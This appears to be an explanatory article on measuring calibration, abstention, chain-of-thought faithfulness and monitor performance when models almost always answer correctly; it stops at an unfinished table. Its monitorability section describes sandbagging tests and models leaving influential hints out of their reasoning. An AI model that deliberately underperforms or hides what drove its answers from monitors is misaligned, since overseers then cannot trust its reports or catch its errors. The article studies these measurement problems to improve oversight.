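# Safety properties measured on tasks that models almost always get right

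## Accuracy, secondary properties and the cases that inform them

Developers and outside evaluators test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. They usually report accuracy, the share of answers that are right, as the main result. A model that gets 980 of 1,000 questions right has an accuracy of 98 percent.

Accuracy leaves out much that matters to people who rely on a model's answers, so evaluators also report secondary properties, meaning properties measured besides accuracy. These include whether the model's confidence matches its results, whether it declines to answer when it would be wrong, and whether its written reasoning reveals what drove the answer. Secondary properties are central to arguments about safety because mistakes do less harm when the model flags them, and misbehaviour is easier to catch when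 it shows in the reasoning.

An evaluator can observe most secondary properties on only some of a model's answers, called the informative cases. To learn whether a model flags its mistakes, for example, the evaluator has to look at the answers it got wrong. A model that gets 980 of 1,000 answers right supplies 20 informative cases for this question, and a more accurate model would supply fewer.

A task is near-ceiling if the tested model gets it right almost every time, with roughly 95 percent accuracy or higher. This depends on the model as well as the task, just as a primary-school spelling test is easy for most adults but hard for a six-year-old. A task's difficulty for the tested model, measured by that model's accuracy on it, is called model-relative difficulty.

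### Confidence and abstention

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes calibration as the condition under which confidence can be used as a proxy for accuracy. It also warns that standard performance metrics do not measure how well a model estimates its uncertainty.

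The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the *n* answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model that answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly states 100 percent confidence every time, all its answers fall into one bin and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02. If it states 98 percent every time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 20 wrong answers.

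Small samples also make calibration hard to measure. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for models that read optical pulse signals, notes that in practice only a few bins contribute to the ECE, and that the number of bins determines how many answers each one holds and therefore how good its estimates are. The usual estimate is also biased on limited data. In simulations in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025), the bias was worse for better-calibrated models, which makes an apparent improvement in calibration hard to trust.

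A second measure, AUROC, addresses the model that always says 98 percent. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A teacher who cannot guess the pass rate, but can nearly always tell which of two pupils will pass, has a high AUROC but may be badly calibrated.

Abstention is declining to answer, ideally when the answer would have been wrong. Its two measures are coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those questions. Hedging is a milder form, where the model answers but marks the answer as doubtful.

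*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes a system that clears some cases automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. With a target of 95 percent accuracy, it cleared 14 percent of cases (its coverage) and was right on 96.8 percent of them, a selective risk of 3.2 percent. An untuned baseline cleared 29 percent of cases at a selective risk of 14.1 percent. These figures come from 200 random splits of 1,000 cases into halves, one for setting the threshold and one for testing. The method allows accuracy to fall below its guaranteed floor in 5 percent of splits. Accuracy on the common class fell below the floor in 1.5 percent of splits. The 1,000 cases were enough for the system as a whole but far too few for the rare class, which had only about 75 cases per split and fell below the floor in 46 percent of splits.

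### Faithfulness and monitorability

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Faithfulness is how far that text reflects what produced the answer. If a shopper chose a cereal because it was on offer but says he chose it for its fibre, his explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

Evaluators cannot directly observe what produced an answer, so they often introduce a cause themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it. This is called the hint test. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then pick one of the other options at random and repeat the question with an opening line saying that a Stanford professor favours that option. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option. A second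 model then judges whether the chain of thought mentions the hint in substance.

At the third step, a case is informative only if the hint changed the model's answer, since otherwise there is no influence to detect. On a near-ceiling task, the first answer is nearly always right, so the hint nearly always points to a wrong option. A model that reliably finds the right answer is probably harder to sway with such a hint.

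On three small models and three question sets, Zaman and Srivastava found that at least 80 percent of the switched answers came with no mention of the hint. They dispute the usual reading of that result. When they sampled 16 attempts per case, one model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90 percent of cases, while the other two did so in less than half. Extra attempts did little to increase mentions of hints hidden in metadata or visual marks. An account that omits the hint can therefore be incomplete rather than false, and a hint test is best read as a measure of disclosure.

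An older approach, which *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews, is to cut the model's reasoning short, insert a mistake in it or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer changes, the reasoning affected it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the written steps may have played no part in producing the answer, or the question may have been easy enough for the model to answer without them.

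Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model did, including misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it as the ability of a monitor, typically another model, to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The chain of thought must contain enough to reveal misbehaviour, but it need not include every step. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with long multiplication. If a model skips the step "2×2=4", its reasoning is not fully faithful, but any monitor that knows the fact can still follow it. *Lie to Me* cites work showing the reverse, in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

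The usual score for a monitor is g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses. It multiplies the monitor's sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) by its specificity (the share of clean cases it doesn't flag). If a monitor flags 8 of 10 runs in which the model cheated and passes 90 of 100 honest ones, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Sensitivity is estimated from only 10 runs here, compared with 100 for specificity, and a better-behaved model would leave even fewer runs for estimating sensitivity.

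### When informative cases run out

The table shows how many informative cases each kind of measurement can draw on when a model gets 980 of 1,000 questions right.

| Measurement | Informative cases | Supply at 980 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration (ECE) | All answers, but each confidence level needs its own | 1,000, probably crowded into the top bins |
| Ranking of right above wrong answers (AUROC) | Wrong answers, compared with right ones | 20 |
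| Abstention and hedging | Answers that are wrong, or would have been | 20 |
| Hint test | Answers that switched to the hinted option | Depends on how often the hint works |
| Tampering with the reasoning | Questions for which the model needs its reasoning | Unknown, probably few |
| Monitoring for misbehaviour | Runs in which the model misbehaved | Possibly none |

An evaluator can use questions that a model would answer correctly to detect needless abstentions. If a test contains only such questions, needless abstentions are all the evaluator can detect, and a model that never abstains gets the best score.

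*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of the last row of the table. It studies a Google DeepMind model that refines a whole block of text at once instead of writing word by word, and uses OpenAI's published tests to check whether the model's reasoning is as monitorable as that of its conventional relative, Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one available test that relies on spotting a property of the outcome, such as cheating, so that test could not be scored. The paper also leaves out five tests that plant a cue, because at least one of the two models reacted too little to the cue. Its finding that the two models are similarly monitorable is based on the remaining tests.

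Evaluators handle the shortage with different cut-offs. Guan and colleagues do not report a result for a cue-based test when fewer than 10 percent of the problems show a positive effect, or for other tests when there are fewer than three positive cases. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses a cut-off of 5 percent for cue-based tests. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) averages over every question on which the cue raised the rate of the target behaviour. A test in which the cue works on 7 percent of problems could therefore be reported in one paper and left out of another. Three positive cases is also a very low minimum, since a monitor that catches all three might have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 44 to 100 percent.

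When a behavior becomes rare, a filter that is too loose counts noise as cases of it. Guan and colleagues describe a test of sandbagging, which is deliberately giving worse answers than one could. Late in a large training run, the cue that suggested a wrong answer had almost stopped working. Many of the wrong answers still counted were ordinary mistakes, often not even the answer the cue suggested, and the monitor got no credit for finding no sandbagging in them. This made monitorability seem to fall, which would be alarming if it meant that the model had learned to hide what it was doing. When the team used separate samples to select the problems and to compute the score, too few problems qualified from about training step 600 onward, and the apparent drop disappeared from the reportable results.

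OpenAI acknowledges that as models misbehave less in controlled tests, tests that rely on catching misbehaviour have fewer examples to use. Tests of ordinary reasoning, such as whether a monitor can tell which theorem a model used, remain usable. OpenAI calls it an open question how well those tests predict real failures.

### Intervals for small counts

If the model with 980 right answers hedged on 12 of its 20 errors, its observed hedging rate would be 60 percent. The true rate could be quite different, because 20 errors is a small sample.

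The standard approach treats each case as a toss of a weighted coin with an unknown probability *p*. The evaluator sees *k* successes in *n* tosses and computes the observed share p̂ = *k*/*n*. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around p̂ built by a method that would capture the true *p* in 95 of 100 repetitions of the test. The textbook version borrows the bell curve of the normal distribution:

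$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few results or the share is close to 0 or 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not use it on language model tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests whose true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time.

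Near the ceiling, the interval does worse than that average. The formula computes its margin from p̂, so when the model makes no errors the margin is zero, as if the error rate were known exactly. A model with a true error rate of 2 percent will answer 100 questions without an error about 13 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 100), and each time the interval will contain only zero and exclude the true rate. With one, two or three errors, the lower end of the interval falls below zero for almost any test length.

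The Wilson interval avoids both faults. It collects all the values of *p* that would make the observed share unsurprising, and takes the margin from *p* instead of from p̂. Solving for *p* gives, with *z* = 1.96,

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The added terms pull the centre towards one half and keep the width above zero, but their effect shrinks as *n* grows. For 12 out of 20, the centre is 0.584 and the margin is 0.197.

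| Observed | Share | 95% Wilson interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors in 1,000 | 2% | 1.3 to 3.1% | 1.1 to 2.9% |
| Hedged on 12 of 20 | 60% | 39 to 78% | 39 to 81% |
| Hedged on 16 of 20 | 80% | 58 to 92% | 62 to 98% |
| Hedged on 19 of 20 | 95% | 76 to 99% | 85 to 105% |
| Hedged on 20 of 20 | 100% | 84 to 100% | 100 to 100% |
| Hedged on 240 of 400 | 60% | 55 to 65% | 55 to 65% |

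The same test therefore estimates the error rate to within about a percentage point, but the range for the hedging rate is 39 points wide. Reporting both figures under "n = 1,000" may lead readers to trust them equally. Estimating the 60 percent hedging rate to within about 5 points would take 400 errors, which at a 2 percent error rate means asking 20,000 questions.

Comparing two models is harder still. Suppose each makes 20 errors, and the first hedges on 12 of them (60%) and the second on 16 (80%). An interval for the difference, computed by a small-sample method that Bowyer and colleagues mention as an improvement on the normal approximation, runs from 8 points in favour of the first model to 44 in favour of the second. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.30, meaning that if the two models hedged equally often, a difference at least this large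 would appear in about three comparisons out of ten. These counts therefore don't establish that the models differ. With the same rates and 400 errors per model, the interval would run from 14 to 26 points in favour of the second model, which is clear evidence of a difference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired analysis when two models answer the same questions, but that helps little here because the models may fail on different questions.

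Even the Wilson interval overstates precision if the cases are not independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals are too narrow when questions come in clusters, such as several about one passage of text. Twenty errors that mostly stem from one kind of question provide less evidence than twenty independent errors, and some may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

### How common saturation is

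Small error counts matter because many benchmarks are close to their limit. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several leading models score above 90 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It also reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, but rightly notes that developers can leave out a score for reasons other than a benchmark being near its limit.

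Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) give the fullest count of saturated benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which covers 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models can no longer be reliably distinguished and are close to the best score observed. Their index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. On MATH-500, the top five scores ran from 98.2 to 99.2 percent, a gap of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.034, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

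By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or above), and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated (54.5 percent of those over five years old, compared with 42.9 percent of those under two), but the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

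The figure of 29 depends on a convention. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions in the standard error with its square root, so MATH-500 counts as having about 22 questions. With the full 500, its index would be 0.14, which is low on their scale. When they tested this choice, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same category, so the ranking is less sensitive to this choice than the count is. Even with all 500 questions, the best and fifth-best models on MATH-500 remain within the usual margin of error of each other.

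The study is about ranking models by accuracy, and it mentions calibration only in passing, as one way that models with similar scores may differ. A saturated benchmark can still provide plenty of informative cases. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, had an index of 0.99 with its top models at about 79 percent. It no longer separates those models, but each still gets roughly 210 of 1,000 questions wrong, enough to study how a model handles its errors. On MATH-500, by contrast, the best model made four errors and the fifth-best made nine.

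## Stated confidence on easy and hard tests

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have documented this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s. If language models show it too, calibration results from a test where they get almost everything right may not carry over to harder tasks, where a model that appeared underconfident could be very overconfident.

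Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in eleven models. They preregistered the study, committing to their measurements and analyses in advance, but they describe the comparison of easy and hard tests as post hoc.

### Eleven models on six question sets

The models answered six sets of questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. On most multiple-choice questions they gave a probability for every option, and the researchers counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so a model that averages 90 percent confidence and gets 80 percent right is overconfident by 10 points. A negative figure means underconfidence.

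Four of the sets are ordinary tests: SciQ (science trivia), SAT-EN (reading comprehension from the American college entrance exam), BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) and LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from the law school entrance exam). In HaluEval, the model is given an answer presented as its own and estimates how likely it is to be right. About half of these answers are false. The researchers built the remaining set, LifeEval.

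The table averages the study's results over the eleven models.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

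On the two easy sets, ten of the eleven models were underconfident. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model and the least accurate on both. On the logic puzzles, the models were overconfident by 25 points on average.

Michael and colleagues report overall confidence of 88 percent and accuracy of 79 percent, and conclude that models are overconfident on average. This nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. If the six question sets are weighted equally, confidence is about 80 percent and accuracy about 73 percent. If the study had used only SciQ and SAT-EN, the same models would have appeared underconfident.

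Overconfidence doesn't always rise as accuracy falls in the table, since HaluEval and LifeEval have the lowest accuracy but less overconfidence than the logic puzzles. The sets also differ in format and subject, so differences between them may not be due to difficulty alone. The logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because the same questions were hard for some models and easy for others. Seven models got 29 to 45 percent of them right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. The other four got 95 to 97 percent right. Three of these were overconfident by at most 4.4 points, and OpenAI's o3 was underconfident by 15. On average, the four stronger models were 59 points more accurate than the other seven but only 16 points more confident.

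This comparison rests on few questions. The researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. The seven weaker models still made dozens of errors each, enough to show that they were badly overconfident. The four stronger models made only three or four errors each, so we can tell almost nothing about how confident they are when wrong.

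### LifeEval: one question at many levels of difficulty

LifeEval varies the difficulty while keeping the question the same. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the person's age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The tasks range from guessing to within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80, which is easy, to guessing to within one year for someone known only to have been born, which is nearly hopeless.

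The researchers score each guess with life tables from the US Social Security Administration. For a person of sex *s* who has reached age *a*, the true probability that a guess *k* falls within *r* years is

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that such a person lives to age *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. Each answer therefore has a known probability of being right, and luck plays no part in the score. This was a change from the preregistered plan, which would have marked each answer simply as right or wrong.

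At the narrowest range, the models stated 34.2 percent confidence on average when the true probability was 9.6 percent. At the widest range, they stated 80.5 percent when the true probability was 92.0 percent. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two ranges, while stated confidence rose by 46.

The models differed greatly in how much they lowered their confidence on harder questions. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows as difficulty rises, where difficulty is one minus the probability that the best possible guess would be right. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was practically the same whether it had to be right to within one year or twenty. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053.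 The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged 0.17, and the six chat models averaged 0.73.

Some models may have memorised the life tables. A second model screened the answers and found strong evidence of this in 71 percent of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers excluded answers with any such evidence, but this left only 35 to 45 questions for each of the three models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test because it showed almost no sign of knowing the tables, and its slope was still only 0.18. This suggests that a model's confidence can follow difficulty fairly closely without memorisation.

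### Three explanations of the hard-easy effect

The simplest explanation is that a model's confidence varies too little with difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, provides separate evidence for this. The models rated the hardest tasks as hard, but on the rest their difficulty ratings barely tracked how often they succeeded.

A second explanation is regression to the mean, which Erev, Wallsten and Budescu set out for human judgement in 1994. Suppose a forecaster's stated probabilities are right on average, but each is off by a random amount. Her 95 percent forecasts will include a disproportionate number that are too high, so she will be right less than 95 percent of the time and look overconfident. If an analyst instead selects events that were almost certain to happen, her forecasts will mostly be too low, because there is little room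 to overestimate, and she will look underconfident. The same forecasts can therefore look overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the analyst sorts them.

LifeEval rules out the sorting part of this explanation. It grouped answers by the width of the range, which was set before the model stated any confidence. Random errors that were as often too high as too low would cancel out within each group, but confidence for the narrowest range was 25 points too high.

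Michael and colleagues favour a broader explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. A doctor who can't tell severe cases from mild ones might sensibly give all her patients similar odds, and a model that can't tell hard questions from easy ones might likewise state confidence close to its usual success rate. This could plausibly explain the results on trivia and logic puzzles, where the difficulty is hidden. It fits LifeEval less well, since the question states how wide the range is and Claude Haiku 3 hardly used that information.

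The third explanation is that the ends of the scale limit the possible errors in confidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that much of the hard-easy effect in people is an artefact of how researchers measure it, partly because confidence cannot go above 100 percent. If a model is almost always right, any large error in its confidence must be an underestimate.

This upper limit probably accounts for some of the underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN, but not for how much it varies. On SciQ, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy (98.1 and 97.6 percent), but o3's stated confidence averaged 82.7 percent and Gemini's averaged 95.4 percent. The limit also can't explain the overconfidence on the logic puzzles, where the seven weaker models averaged 78 percent confidence and 37 percent accuracy, both well away from 0 and 100 percent.

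The best-supported explanation for the overconfidence on hard questions is therefore that models' stated confidence responds poorly to difficulty. The underconfidence on easy questions is harder to interpret, because when models get almost every answer right, their stated confidence can hardly be too high.

### Newer models

The eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and even the newest, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind today's best. The newer studies below together suggest that the effect has weakened in some models and persists in others, though none of them repeats LifeEval.

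ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, including the hard ones. Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released at about the same time, was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

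The results for one of the four question types are contrary to the hard-easy effect. This type consists of questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as what colour a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner was on a certain day. The models mostly stated 25 percent confidence, the chance of guessing right among four options, and were right more often than that. A model can infer from the format of these questions how low its confidence should be, which it cannot do with ordinary hard questions.

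Three studies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, show how much calibration can vary between tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the model's mean confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The models tested a month earlier were overconfident by up to 29 points.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a large gap between confidence and accuracy in the same model when it answered questions from documents. When the evidence was easy to find, the 123 answers it rated at 90 percent or above had a mean confidence of 98.5 percent, and 83 percent of them were right. When the evidence was buried, mean confidence was 97.7 percent over 123 answers, and 79 percent of them were right. The four-point drop in accuracy is within the noise for a test of this size, but confidence barely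 changed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one.

The hardest of the three tasks was research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a version of the model called Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After an audit removed 13, the model's mean confidence in the remaining 87 was 62 percent. It solved nine, or 10 percent, and the team checked the proofs by computer.

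The model's confidence ratings were still informative. It solved 2 of the 42 problems it had rated in the fifties and 3 of the 8 it had rated in the eighties. A mathematician could use such ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

Regression to the mean is a serious rival explanation for the gap of about 51 points, because the model chose the problems by its own confidence. It could have listed thousands of conjectures, and those it overrated were more likely to pass the 50 percent cutoff. The gap therefore overstates how overconfident the model would be on problems someone else had chosen. But a user who asks the model which problems it can solve is relying on that same selection, so the advice is equally misleading whatever the cause.

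### What calibration error can register near the ceiling

If a model answers 98 percent of a test's questions correctly, its average stated confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 2 points, even if it is completely certain of every wrong answer. Its average confidence can fall short of its accuracy by up to 98 points. A near-ceiling test can therefore reveal substantial underconfidence but only slight overconfidence overall.

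The expected calibration error (ECE) has the same limitation. The table compares the two imaginary models described earlier, one always stating 100 percent confidence and the other 98 percent, with a third whose confidence is lower when it is wrong. It also gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both measures.

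| Stated confidence, with 980 of 1,000 right | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | Does confidence identify the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every answer | +2.0 | 0.020 | 0.0200 | No |
| 98% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | No |
| 90% on right answers, 50% on wrong ones | −8.8 | 0.108 | 0.0148 | Yes, all of them |

The third model is the most useful, because a user who checked every answer given with less than 90 percent confidence would catch all 20 errors. Yet it has by far the worst ECE, and its Brier score is the best by only 0.005. The high ECE of o3 on SciQ (0.15, against 0.03 for Gemini 2.5 Pro) is therefore no evidence that its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well. Testing that would require a measure that compares confidence on right and wrong answers, such as AUROC.

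Chance adds a further complication. ECE takes the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so random gaps add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a model states a confidence of *p* on *n* answers and each has exactly that chance of being right. All the answers fall into one bin, and the expected ECE is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat p-p|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the share that turn out right. For 1,000 answers this gives 0.0035 at 98 percent accuracy and 0.012 at 60 percent, though the true calibration error is zero in both cases. In absolute terms the noise is smaller near the ceiling. But 0.0035 is 18 percent of the error rate at 98 percent accuracy, while 0.012 is only 3 percent of the error rate at 60 percent. Splitting the answers into ten equal bins makes matters worse. At 98 percent accuracy, each bin would hold about two errors, and chance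 alone would produce an ECE of about 0.011, more than half the error rate.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated the problem with realistic confidence scores and found that the upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Chance can widen or narrow a real gap, but it can only create one where none exists. The bias can also be downward, since a wide bin may combine overconfident and underconfident answers and hide both. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of answers, along with estimators that correct for the bias. In their tests on ten image classifiers, selecting by the standard ECE identified the best method of correcting the model's confidence for three, while selecting by one of their alternatives did so for seven.

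Another remedy is to compare the measured ECE with what it would be under perfect calibration. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this for Jev, a model that estimates the probability that another model's output shows a failure such as sycophancy or deception. They kept Jev's stated probabilities but replaced the real labels with random ones, so that an output rated at 30 percent had a 30 percent chance of being labeled a failure. This made Jev's probabilities correct by construction, so any remaining ECE was due to chance. They repeated the draw 1,000 times for each benchmark.

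Jev's median ECE over 31 benchmarks was 0.168. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored 0.074 by chance, which is nearly half as much. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's ECE was above the level that chance alone would exceed only one time in twenty, so most of the benchmarks show real miscalibration. Guo and colleagues found that combining all the benchmarks lowered ECE to 0.047, because Jev's estimates were too high on some and too low on others. The 88 and 79 percent figures above are also averages over many question sets, so they can hide errors in the same way.

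Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE of 0.01 on the logic puzzles is the best in the eleven-model study. A perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.012 with 86 questions and a mean confidence of 98 percent, so the result is as good as it could be. But it is based on only three errors, and a moderately miscalibrated model could easily have matched it. The underconfidence on SciQ is better supported, because a five-point gap over 995 questions is several times what chance would produce.

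### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created because models were scoring near the maximum on easier benchmarks. It is one of few tests with accuracy and calibration error available for dozens of models, so it shows how calibration scores change as models get better at a hard test.

The error on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is not ECE but its root-mean-square version, which squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root:

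$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m)-\mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

This measure gives more weight to large gaps. It is never smaller than ECE with the same bins, or than the overall gap between mean confidence and accuracy. A model's mean confidence can therefore be at most its accuracy plus its calibration error, and the last column shows this maximum.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible mean confidence |
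|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| First place | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |

When the exam appeared in early 2025, the models had accuracies below 10 percent and calibration errors above 80. The leading model now has an accuracy of 54.8 percent and an error of 39. Higher accuracy can account for nearly all of this drop in error, even if models are no better at recognizing their mistakes. A model that always stated 90 percent confidence would have an error of 85 at 5 percent accuracy and 35 at 55 percent. On the leaderboard, the top model's accuracy is 52 points higher than the bottom model's (2.7 percent accuracy, error 89), and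 its error is 50 points lower.

For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected faulty questions and answer keys in the exam and ran the same models on both versions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33 to 43 percent and its calibration error fell from 45 to 36. For each of the seven models, the fall in error matched the rise in accuracy to within two points. On the corrected questions alone, the two matched to within about three points. GPT-5.2's accuracy on those questions rose by 38 points and its error fell by 35. Zhai and colleagues reasonably conclude that the corrected exam measures calibration more faithfully, but because the models had not changed, none of the improvement came from better self-knowledge.

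The organisers' method of choosing questions probably inflated the early errors as well. They considered a question only if several leading models had failed it, or had done no better than chance when it was multiple-choice. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60 percent confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 400 of them wrong. On an exam made up of those 400, it would show 60 percent confidence and zero accuracy. This is regression to the mean again, and it most affects the models that the organisers used to filter the questions. It would affect later models less to the extent that they make different mistakes, which may explain some of the improvement since 2025.

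Comparing models of equal accuracy removes the effect of accuracy on calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-place model both get about 46 percent right, but Gemini's calibration error is 51 and the other model's is 20. Further down the leaderboard, a model with 20.3 percent accuracy has an error of 34, while one with 19.4 percent accuracy has an error of 65. Differences this large must come from the models' stated confidence, which reflects their poor performance on the exam much better in some models than in others.

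Low calibration error does not show that a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model with 46 percent accuracy would have almost no calibration error if it gave 46 percent confidence for every answer, just as a model with 98 percent accuracy would if it always gave 98 percent. The exam does, however, supply enough wrong answers to test for that distinction. At 46 percent accuracy, there are about 1,350 wrong answers to compare with the right ones, but there would be only 50 if a model reached 98 percent.

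## Abstaining and flagging errors when errors are few

A model's confidence can appear to flag errors very well on easy material and poorly on hard material. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two image models that made almost no errors on clear photographs and dozens on dark ones.

### Two image models in good and bad light

The models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, are small enough to run on a home computer. They named the dish in each of 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous then degraded the photographs in six ways, at three levels of severity each, and repeated the test. There were 19 conditions, including the original photographs.

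The study compares stated confidence with internal confidence, which is the average probability the model assigned to each piece of its answer while generating it. SmolVLM rarely stated a usable number, so the table includes only its internal confidence. The table gives AUROC with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Condition (100 images each) | Qwen2-VL errors | Stated confidence | Internal confidence | SmolVLM errors | Internal confidence |
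|---|---|---|---|---|---|
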